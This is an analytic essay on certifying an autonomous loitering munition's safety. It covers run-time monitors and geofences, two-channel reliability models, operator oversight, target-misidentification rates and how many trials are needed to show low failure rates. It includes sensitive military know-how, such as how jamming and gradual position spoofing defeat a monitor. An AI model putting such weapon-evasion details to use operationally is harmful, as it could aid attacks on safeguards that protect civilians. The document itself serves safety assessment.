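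Suppose an enemy jams the satellite signal, so the monitor has to find its position by matching camera pictures to a stored map. Heavy snow causes classifier errors and also hides the roads and field edges that the map matching relies on. If the monitor misses one unsafe attempt in 10 under these conditions, the total becomes one flight in 1,000.

The monitor's average failure rate would not show how often it fails when the classifier is wrong. If the monitor gets its position wrong on only one flight in 10,000 when the classifier behaves well, its average failure rate is about one in 910. Multiplying that by the classifier's error rate of one in 100 gives one unsafe attack in 91,000 flights, which is about 90 times too low. The board needs the monitor's failure rate when the classifier has gone wrong, so testers have to cause classifier errors deliberately.

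The same calculation can set a target for the learned component. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes deriving the reliability required of a network from the larger system, in which the backup may be hardware, conventional software or another network. If the board will accept one unsafe attack in 100,000 flights and the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, the guidance program may make an unsafe attempt on one flight in 100. Without the monitor, the program would have to meet the limit of one in 100,000. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats this single-channel arrangement as the weakest for safety and reliability, because a failure anywhere in the channel makes the whole channel fail.

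### A simple channel that may have no faults

Two programs can fail together even when they share no parts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will therefore usually fail together more often than once in a million.

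Littlewood and Rushby took their solution from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down. They suggest estimating the probability that the simple system contains any fault that could cause a critical failure, rather than how often it fails.

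Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex channel fails on a given occasion and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple channel contains a fault. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is faulty. The simple channel's design is fixed, so whether it is faulty doesn't change from one occasion to the next. A failure of the complex channel therefore doesn't alter the chance that the simple one is faulty. Even on the cautious assumption that a faulty simple channel never prevents a system failure, the chance that the system fails is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

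This argument assumes that both probabilities are known, but in practice assessors only have beliefs about them. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may start to suspect that the engineers misunderstood a requirement that applies to both channels. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for causes common to both:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>

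If C is one in 100,000, the figure for the complex channel is one in 1,000 and the figure for the simple channel is one in 100, the limit is about one in 50,000. Common causes, represented by C, account for half of that limit.

They also treat the case in which one channel operates the system and the other only monitors it, as on the munition. The result has a similar form, with a term for failures of shared parts such as sensors. Suppose the guidance program makes an unsafe attempt on one flight in 100, the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a relevant fault, and a shared failure defeats both on one flight in 10,000. The total is 11 unsafe attacks in 100,000 flights. Making the guidance program's unsafe attempts ten times rarer would reduce this only to 10.1, because the shared failures remain. A board that ignored the classifier's record and assumed an unsafe attempt on every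 flight would calculate 110.

This method is attractive to a safety board because it turns process evidence about the geofence into a probability. The probability is still a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing it, and one failure in final testing would invalidate the claim. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults as long as they hardly ever cause a failure.

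### Results from flight and simulation

The best-known run-time assurance system in military service, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, monitors a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map, takes control when a crash is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example and classes the pilot as the unassured function, since even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force began fielding the F-16 system in 2014 and by the early 2020s credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

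That record is good evidence that a simple monitor can save an aircraft from a complex controller's errors. It is weaker evidence about munitions, because terrain is mapped and doesn't move. Flying into terrain is also always dangerous, but whether an attack is wrong depends on what is on the ground.

Tests with learned controllers have been more limited. In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues built a demonstration in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft, with monitors arranged according to the 2017 ASTM standard. They reported that the monitors kept the aircraft safe when the network was defective. In 2022 and 2023, AI programs flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, over California, including in mock dogfights against a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but, according to the Air Force, never had to during the dogfights. This result was encouraging for the AI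 but provided little evidence about the safeguard, because a monitor that never has to act produces no data on how often it fails when needed.

### False alarms

A monitor can also stop a flight that was going well. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains and the performance lost by using it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test flights would have left the search area, and the monitor aborts nine of them, along with 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. It removes nine-tenths of the hazard, but about 50 of its 59 aborts are unnecessary. Commanders who see mostly unnecessary aborts will want a less sensitive monitor or a way to turn it off.

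The designers of the F-16 system put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third, because pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted them needlessly.

Suppressing false alarms can also disable a monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines over Europe in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored the device's alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers were probably trying to avoid false alarms.

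A monitor can work as specified and still make things worse. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor on their Airbus A300 triggered a reset that blanked their main instruments. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Code analysis would not have found a programming error, because the mistake was in the choice of what to monitor.

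The choice of trigger threshold therefore affects both safety and performance. ASTM advises designers to write an acceptable false alarm rate into the specification of the larger system, which for a weapon the programme office would normally control. To keep its own pass criterion, a safety board could set a maximum residual hazard and let the programme reduce false alarms only as far as that limit allows.

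Some developers want a monitor that recognises the network's errors, which is much harder than checking a position. One attempt is the munition's existing rule, which blocks an attack when the classifier's score is too low. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, warn that in complex networks these scores don't fully represent uncertainty and can't guarantee a warning of failure. For example, the classifier may give a high score when it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. A second network could look for such mistakes, but the board would then have to certify that network too.

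### Jamming and the lack of a safe state

A geofence depends on accurate position data, and armies routinely jam satellite navigation. In May 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that jamming in Ukraine had cut the success rate of American Excalibur shells, which steer by satellite, to below 10 percent.

A munition that loses its positioning signal can estimate its position from motion sensors, but the error grows. Suppose it grows by 20 metres a minute in a search area one kilometre wide. The trigger threshold starts 200 metres inside the boundary and has to move inwards at the same rate. After five minutes the threshold is 300 metres inside, which leaves a strip 400 metres wide. After 15 minutes the thresholds from opposite sides meet in the middle, and the munition has to end its search. The monitor can handle this safely because it detects the loss of signal.

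False position signals are more dangerous. The input manager will reject a sudden jump of 500 metres, but it may accept an error that an enemy introduces a few metres at a time. The monitor would then work as designed while the munition left the search area. A second position source helps only if the same attack can't affect it.

A monitor that detects a problem must also have a safe state in which to put the weapon. Littlewood and Rushby regard two-channel designs as most suitable for systems that have a safe state, such as a reactor that either channel can shut down. The Department of Defense defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the current operation and surroundings. For example, an armed weapon is unsafe in a depot but counts as safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The department's guide calls for an abort function that puts the system in a safe state,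 but a flying munition has few good options. It can circle until its battery runs out, disarm and crash, or fly to a disposal area the operator chose. A crash can injure people on the ground and leave explosives behind.

Near the target, it may be too late to abort. Suppose the munition descends at 40 metres per second in its dive and needs 80 metres of height to pull out. Nothing the monitor detects in the last two seconds can prevent the impact, and a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second could drive 30 metres into the danger area in that time.

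The ASTM standard makes this gap explicit through its definition of coverage. Designers list all the conditions in which at least one monitor works and all those in which at least one recovery function works:

coverage = (conditions with a working monitor) ∩ (conditions with a working recovery function)

The symbol ∩ means the conditions on both lists. Designers must keep the system within them, and Nagarajan and colleagues write that any gap requires either new monitors and recovery functions or a ban on operating there. The last two seconds of the dive have a monitor but no recovery function. A munition that attacks by crashing into its target can't avoid those seconds, so it can't comply with the standard all the way to impact. Its designers can at best put a final check just before the point of no return and count whatever happens afterwards as remaining risk.

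### The operator as a monitor

Unlike a geofence, a person can recognise a bus. The Department of Defense therefore counts an operator who approves or stops an action as one form of checkpoint. According to Nagy and Miller, this arrangement can fail in several ways, including over-reliance on the machine, events that move too fast for people and machines to decide, and enemy jamming.

A munition descending at 40 metres per second takes seven and a half seconds to dive from 300 metres. The last two seconds are too late for an abort, and sending the video to the operator and the command back might take another second. That would leave the operator four and a half seconds to notice the dive, recognise that the target is a bus and press the abort button.

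Operators have made fatal mistakes even with about a minute to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory panel later reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

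Over-reliance has also appeared in experiments without the pressure of combat. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch instruments during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those working without it. Students aren't trained operators, so the figures may not carry over to a weapon crew, but the experiment shows that an aid can make people worse at catching the events it misses.

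The board therefore can't multiply the classifier's error rate by an operator's general error rate. Suppose operators reject 95 percent of buses in ordinary video but only 60 percent of the buses that the classifier has marked as armoured vehicles. If the classifier marks a bus this way on one flight in 100, the munition attacks a bus on one flight in 250. Using the general figure would give one in 2,000. Littlewood and Rushby's result for a simple channel doesn't help here, because nobody could plausibly claim that an operator never makes mistakes. The operator and the classifier also use the same camera, so mud on the lens affects both.

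The operator's value as a safeguard also depends on what the munition does when it loses radio contact. Jamming stops a munition that needs approval for each attack, but if the operator can only call off attacks, a jammed munition will attack without that safeguard. Directive 3000.09 prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when they lose communications. This restriction doesn't cover the hypothetical munition, which is an autonomous weapon. Its developers could add a similar one, but an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming it, which gives an army a strong reason to leave the decision to the classifier.

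## Target misidentification as both a safety hazard and a performance error

Inside the search area, only the classifier can keep a loitering munition from attacking a bus instead of a tank. Such an attack is a performance error and possibly also a mishap, so the testers and the safety board may judge the same event from the same data.

### Sorting the mishaps

In its 2021 guide on unmanned systems, the Department of Defense lists five example mishaps and bases all of the guide's safety recommendations on them. For each mishap, the table gives a typical hazard control and shows whether a board could verify that control without measuring how accurately the weapon recognises targets.

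| Mishap | Typical control | Verifiable without recognition accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal operation or degraded performance | Return to a safe state when a part fails | Mostly, but a classifier that gets worse in snow also fits this category |
| Inadvertent firing | Separate arm and fire messages, and no power to the firing circuit until it is needed | Yes |
| Firing on unintended targets | Correct identification | No |
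| Damage to the weapon's own platform | Areas at which the weapon cannot point or fire | Yes |
| Collision | Planned routes and distance sensors | Mostly |

The guide bars AI from controlling firing circuits and fuzes. It also calls for at least two independent messages, in the right order, before a weapon fires. In one example, a defensive weapon detects a false radar image while its firing circuit still has power. If a switch had cut the power, the false image could not have caused a shot. A tester can check that switch without knowing how often the radar produces false images.

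This protection ends once the operator has armed the weapon on purpose. A conventional program on the munition then sends the fire command when the classifier labels an object as an armoured vehicle. If the classifier mislabels a bus, the munition can attack it even though the messages came from the right source in the right order.

Controls against self-damage depend on geometry. In another of the guide's examples, an uncrewed vehicle uses the wrong no-fire area and shoots into its own structure. Engineers can fit stops that keep the gun from pointing at the structure, and testers can check the stops by moving the gun through its full range.

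Collision is a slightly harder case because some ground vehicles need to tell people from other obstacles, but a cautious vehicle can brake for anything solid. A weapon can't treat every object alike, because its purpose is to attack some and spare the rest.

The guide's wording reflects this difference. It recommends designs that "prevent" inadvertent firing and self-damage, but only designs that "minimize the potential" for firing on friendly forces or unintended targets. The stated aim of the second recommendation is accurate engagement, so the control for this hazard is the same property that performance testers measure.

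### Why a monitor needs the same ability

To block attacks on the wrong vehicles, a run-time monitor would have to decide from a picture whether a vehicle is armoured, which is already the classifier's task. If a second network did this more accurately than the classifier, the developers would have good reason to use it as the classifier.

Simple measurements can still rule out some objects. For example, a program could reject any vehicle longer than 10 metres, and engineers could verify its code by ordinary methods. The program would spare a 12-metre bus if the munition measured the length correctly, but it would not spare a minibus or a lorry as long as a tank. Even a monitor less accurate than the classifier can help if it makes different mistakes, which is why designers add a second sensor.

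### One threshold for safety and performance

The classifier gives each vehicle a score, and the munition attacks if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the munition attack more of the armoured vehicles it sees, but also more of the other vehicles.

Suppose the munitions in one operation examine 1,000 objects, 10 of them valid targets. At a low threshold, the classifier flags 95 percent of the valid targets and 1 percent of the other 990 objects. On average, that produces 9.5 correct attacks and 9.9 wrong ones, so about 51 percent of attacks are unintended engagements. At a high threshold, the classifier flags 80 percent of the valid targets and 0.1 percent of the other objects. That produces an average of 8 correct attacks and about one wrong one, so about 11 percent of attacks are unintended engagements.

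If *d* is the share of valid targets that the classifier flags, *f* is the share of other objects that it flags, and *r* is the share of all objects that are valid targets, then:

share of attacks that are unintended = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + *dr*]

The result depends heavily on *r*, which is a property of the place rather than the weapon:

| Valid targets among the objects examined | Unintended at the low threshold | Unintended at the high threshold |
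|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |

A trial that used equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles would therefore make the munition look very safe, because only about one attack in 100 at the low threshold would hit a civilian vehicle. In an area where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the same munition with the same settings would hit a civilian vehicle in about half of its attacks.

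Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. In the example with 10 valid targets, the munition classifies 98.96 percent of objects correctly at the low threshold, but one that never attacked anything would score 99 percent.

Raising the threshold spares about nine other objects but lets 1.5 more valid targets escape. A safety board would probably welcome the change, but troops facing those tanks might not. Department of Defense directive 3000.09 includes this compromise in its definition of minimising failure, which is reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives".

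A board could set its own limit on *f*, perhaps 0.1 percent, as a separate pass criterion, and forbid the programme office from lowering the threshold without another review. This limit would not determine the share of attacks that hit the wrong object, because that share also depends on where commanders send the munition. The board would therefore also need to restrict the conditions of use.

### Mishap, performance failure or legal question

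People disagree about whether striking the wrong object is a safety matter. The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap to include any unintentional death, whoever the victim is, although its foreword commits the Department of Defense to protecting "personnel" from accidental death and injury, which suggests the armed forces' own people. The standard also covers hazards during use, so it still applies after launch. On a plain reading, an attack on a bus is a mishap if nobody meant to attack a bus. Calling the attack intentional because the operator meant the munition to attack whatever the classifier flagged would excuse almost any fault in an automatic machine.

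Directive 3000.09 treats target misidentification in three ways. It defines a failure partly in performance terms, as an inability to "perform as intended or designed". It also requires system safety work suited to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

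The 2021 guide, the clearest of the three documents, lists firing on unintended targets as a mishap and "erroneous target discrimination" as a safety concern that could lead to one.

The main argument for treating a wrong strike as a mishap is that equipment has killed people its users didn't want to kill, as in any other weapon accident. If safety boards ignore these deaths, the main people counting them before the weapon enters service will be testers who must also show whether it destroys its targets.

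Opponents can argue that identifying targets is the weapon's job, so a wrong identification is only poor performance. A board that limits the error rate also decides how many enemy tanks escape, and its members are experts in munitions rather than tactics. Enemy deception makes it even harder to classify a misidentification as a safety hazard or a performance error. The directive includes decoys among the possible causes of failure, but few people would call it an accident when the enemy deceives a weapon.

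The law of war doesn't settle what rate of target misidentification is acceptable. It forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires precautions, but it doesn't make every honest mistake unlawful. It also barely covers friendly fire, because its rules on choosing targets mainly protect civilians and people out of the fight, not the attacker's own side. Lawyers could therefore approve a weapon without deciding how often it may misidentify targets.

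Pentagon policy has gone further than the law. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) set policy and procedures for the whole department. According to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation*, the policy rests on strategic, moral and operational considerations as well as legal ones. In early 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close offices that did this work. The civilian harm provisions in the safety standard may therefore outlast some of the institutions that support them.

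### Who made the mistake

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes two American cases that show why it matters where the identification went wrong. The article is by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor.

In May 1999, a satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. Because the bomb went where its crew sent it, a performance test would have recorded a hit, and a safety board would have found no fault in the bomb. The attack would still count as an unintended engagement under the current directive.

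In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. Their missiles worked properly, and they shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

The article separates the human decision that something is a legitimate target from the weapon's ability to recognise it. The embassy bombing was a failure of the human decision, while a munition that mistakes a bus for a tank fails at recognition. The distinction is sensible because once a weapon identifies targets for itself, a wrong identification is a fault in the weapon. A safety board therefore has reason to examine it, even if testers and lawyers do too.

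Technology and Society proposes allowing an autonomous weapon to attack moving or unexpected targets only if it identifies them significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. That standard would be demanding but might not give a clear answer. Suppose human operators find 90 percent of valid targets and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of other objects. A munition with a low detection threshold could find more targets than the operators but make more wrong attacks, while a high threshold could have the opposite effect. Someone would still have to decide which kind of error matters more, and the evidence would still be a comparison of performance scores.

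The article also reproduces pictures in which a neural network mislabelled a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses. A bus on its side is rare on a road but more likely on a battlefield. Image recognition has improved since 2019, so the pictures are poor evidence about current networks, but a board should still ask for similar images in a test set.

### The Patriot shootdowns

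Weapons that run conventional software can also attack the wrong target. The Patriot system used hand-written classification rules when it mistook a British Tornado for a missile in March 2003. It made the same mistake with an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world. The aircraft's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but investigators concluded that the transponder probably wasn't working. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

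Britain's Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado as an aircraft accident summary, so at least in that case, the victims' own country treated the misidentification as an accident.

Patriot did well by the usual measure of performance. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's missile defence had been a substantial success, with nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights and that the coalition had deployed many Patriot units. Patriot could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

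If Patriot had only a million chances to make this mistake and made it twice, its false alarm rate was one in 500,000. That is 500 times lower than the munition's rate at its high threshold. But enemy missiles were so rare that Patriot still shot down two friendly aircraft for every nine missiles it engaged.

The investigators could read the classification criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend changing them, but a neural network would have had no written criteria to narrow.

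### Adding a second sensor

One partial remedy is to require two sensors to agree before the munition attacks. Suppose the munition also has an infrared camera with its own classifier, and each classifier flags 95 percent of valid targets and 1 percent of other objects. If their errors were independent, both would flag about 90 percent of valid targets and only 0.01 percent of other objects. With 10 valid targets among 1,000 objects, the share of attacks directed at unintended objects would fall from 51 percent to about 1 percent.

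Vehicles misidentified with one camera are more likely to be misidentified with the other. A lorry with a boxy metal body and a hot engine may look like an armoured vehicle in both pictures. If the infrared classifier repeats 30 percent of the ordinary camera's false alarms, about 25 percent of attacks are still unintended. That is a large improvement, but the board can't know the figure is 30 percent unless someone tests both classifiers on the same difficult objects. The second sensor therefore reduces the hazard, though the board still depends on recognition tests for its evidence.

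Another approach is to combine images before classifying them. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) compared ways of merging visible and infrared images at three distances to illustrate how to find the limits within which an AI system could be certified. The results suggested certification for distances below 4 kilometres. This limit is useful because a program can enforce it, but it comes from measured recognition performance.

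In their comparison, a neural network took about 41 seconds to merge the images at the first distance, while a simpler method took 0.05 seconds and gave broadly similar results on most measures. At 30 metres per second, the munition would fly more than a kilometre before the network finished, although a faster processor might shorten the delay.

A transponder is a more independent check than a second camera, because it identifies a friendly vehicle by a coded radio reply rather than by its appearance. Engineers can test the radio and the codes without measuring the classifier. But a missing reply doesn't prove that a target is hostile. The Tornado was friendly and its reply was missing, and civilian buses don't carry military transponders.

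### No-strike lists and restricted target classes

A no-strike list contains places that a weapon must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A program can check the target's position against the list as it checks the geofence, so the board can verify the program by ordinary methods. But the list can be wrong. In 1999, American databases still had the Chinese embassy at an old address, so checking the coordinates against them didn't reveal that the target was the embassy. The list also covers only fixed places, so it can't protect a bus on the road.

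Armies can also restrict the kinds of target a weapon may attack. The 2021 guide recommends that autonomous functions select only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance, and that an operator's approval of a target should expire after a suitable time. An order to attack only armoured vehicles follows the first recommendation, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise them. Under directive 3000.09, even a particular model of tank is too general to count as a "specific target group", so the munition would remain an autonomous weapon even if it were restricted to that model.

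Some policies permit certain defensive weapons to attack only materiel, meaning equipment and supplies. This restriction rules out a person on foot as an intended target, but the classifier can still mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, and a vehicle usually has people inside.

A restriction helps the board more when a simple device can measure the property that defines the target. A munition that attacked only radars transmitting on certain military frequencies would ignore a bus, which doesn't transmit on them. Engineers could verify the munition's frequency filter without testing any image recognition. The munition might still attack a civilian radar on a nearby frequency, and it would be useless against tanks. The board would gain separate evidence because the army had given up most of what it wanted the munition to do.

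Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, recommend assessing each autonomous capability in a weapon and how the capabilities interact. Developers would record each capability's intended uses, programming methods and known risks. The munition's route planning and target recognition would then have separate entries, so good evidence about one couldn't hide weak evidence about the other.

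In their example of a weapon that recognises faces or body postures, Conn and colleagues list poor performance and firing mistakes together as results of false positives and false negatives. They also ask whether the system could recognise that a person was wounded or surrendering. Similarly, a tank whose crew is surrendering still looks like a tank, so the munition's classifier could identify it correctly even though the attack would be wrong.

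### Abstaining when uncertain

The munition could also abstain from acting on an uncertain classification. The 2021 guide recommends setting confidence limits for a learned model, rejecting predictions outside them, and returning those decisions to a person.

In the example with 10 valid targets, the munition could attack anything above the high threshold by itself and ask the operator about anything between the two thresholds. On average, the operator would receive about 10 cases for every 1,000 objects, of which 1.5 would be valid targets and 8.9 would not. Suppose the operator approves 90 percent of the valid ones and 10 percent of the others. Including the attacks the munition makes by itself, there would be about 9.4 correct attacks and 1.9 wrong ones, so about 17 percent would be unintended. That is much lower than the 51 percent at the low threshold, but higher than the 11 percent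 at the high threshold, because the operator approves some wrong attacks that the munition would not otherwise have made. This arrangement would also attack more valid targets than using the high threshold alone.

If jamming cuts the radio link, the safest rule is to leave every uncertain object alone. The munition then behaves exactly as if it had only the high threshold. It would still make about one wrong attack for every 1,000 objects, because the classifier gives some non-targets a high score. A working radio would not prevent those attacks, because the munition refers only uncertain objects to the operator.

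## How much testing a low failure rate requires

If a board can't read the rule a classifier follows, and no simple monitor can distinguish a bus from a tank, the safety claim has to rest on counting the classifier's errors in trials. The lower the error rate the board wants to rule out, the more trials it needs. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 is expensive but possible, but one in a million usually takes more trials than any test programme can run.

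### A test with no failures

Suppose testers show the classifier *n* civilian vehicles and it wrongly flags none of them. Let *p* be its chance of wrongly flagging a civilian vehicle. If *p* is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the testers find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

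(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, if *n* is large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
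| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Lowering a catastrophic hazard's risk level from High to Serious in the MIL-STD-882E hardware risk matrix would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to Medium would take about 3 million.

The 95 percent measures the reliability of the test, not of the classifier. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, about one series of 2,995 trials in 20 would have no failures by luck. Even a classifier that errs on one in 2,000 vehicles, half the rate the board allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a mistake. The testers can allow one failure, but then they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. If the developers retrain the classifier to fix the failure, the count starts again from zero because the retrained classifier is a new one.

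The claim must also specify whether the failure rate is per vehicle examined or per flight. If the munition examines 100 civilian vehicles on each flight and errs on one in 1,000, the chance of at least one error per flight is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 percent. Reducing that to one flight in 1,000 requires an error rate of about one vehicle in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 error-free trials to support. A component's good score can therefore be a poor guide to how the weapon will behave. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) makes the same general point about technical measures of AI modules.

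### Live firings

No programme can fire a guided weapon 2,995 times just to measure its error rate. If each loitering munition cost $100,000, the munitions alone would cost about $300 million. If a programme could afford 30 firings and all of them succeeded, it could claim only that the failure rate was below 9.5 percent.

Unusually long test records don't support a much lower limit on a weapon's failure rate. By September 2023, the US Navy had counted 191 successful test flights of its Trident II missile, which first flew in 1987. Even if no test flights had failed, 191 successes would support a limit of only about one in 64.

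Testers can run many more trials of the classifier if they don't fire the weapon. They can remove the warhead and fly the camera over vehicles, or feed recorded images into the software. Software engineers have long asked whether such trials make very low failure rates measurable.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), makes the best-known case against certifying very low failure rates by testing. It considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

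They also examined two proposed shortcuts. One extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

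The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The calculation then depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing can't easily show that versions fail independently, either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. Likewise, a short trial in which a munition's two cameras never made the same mistake would be little evidence of how often they will.

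Butler and Finelli wrote that engineers could either accept a more modest reliability requirement or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment, but they liked neither option. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only "relatively modest" reliability levels can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

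This argument is decisive for a failure rate of one in a billion and strong for one in a million. It doesn't rule out a claim of one in 1,000, which may be all a board asks of a target classifier.

Butler and Finelli also conceded that testers could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days if a system received an input only once a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. The classifier seems to come closer than most, because a computer could run it on 3 million recorded pictures in three and a half days at the same speed.

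But somebody has to label each picture correctly. At ten seconds each, 3 million pictures take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. The labels also have to be more accurate than the classifier, because a person who mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 can't confirm an error rate of one in a million. And the pictures have to differ enough to count as separate trials.

### Trials that are not independent

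Video provides many frames but far fewer independent trials. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of object detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos showing people and vehicles in military settings. If all the frames in a video succeeded or failed together, there would be only 80 trials. A test with no failures would then support a failure-rate limit of 3.7 percent, rather than the limit of one in 1,000 that 3,316 independent trials could support.

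Real footage falls somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of frames per video and *ρ* is the correlation between frames in the same video. With about 41 frames per video and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,316 frames are worth about 365 independent trials, and the limit is about 0.8 percent.

In any case, the detectors were far from error-free. The best approached 30 percent average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. None of the detectors had been trained on the military footage. Extra training on civilian drone pictures improved their results on footage shot from the air but worsened them on footage shot from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial.

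Their footage also shows how easily a test set can miss a condition. All the aerial videos came from a site in France with a mild climate, and all the ground-level videos came from Norway, where the team recorded in snow. The collection includes both snow and aerial views, but a board could not use it to judge how well a munition recognises vehicles in snow from above.

### Conditions that differ from the test

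The 3/*n* limit applies to the mix of conditions in the test, so it no longer holds if snow is much more common in the war than in the test. A board could ask for a separate limit for each combination of conditions. But four seasons, three times of day and five kinds of background make 60 combinations, and 2,995 trials without a failure in each would take about 180,000 vehicles.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used to train or test it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites benchmarks suggesting that even large models specialised for such imagery handle some shifts better than others. One response is to add a detector that compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm when they look too different. On the munition, an alarm could end the search. The board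 would then need more trials under changed conditions to learn how often the detector misses a dangerous change.

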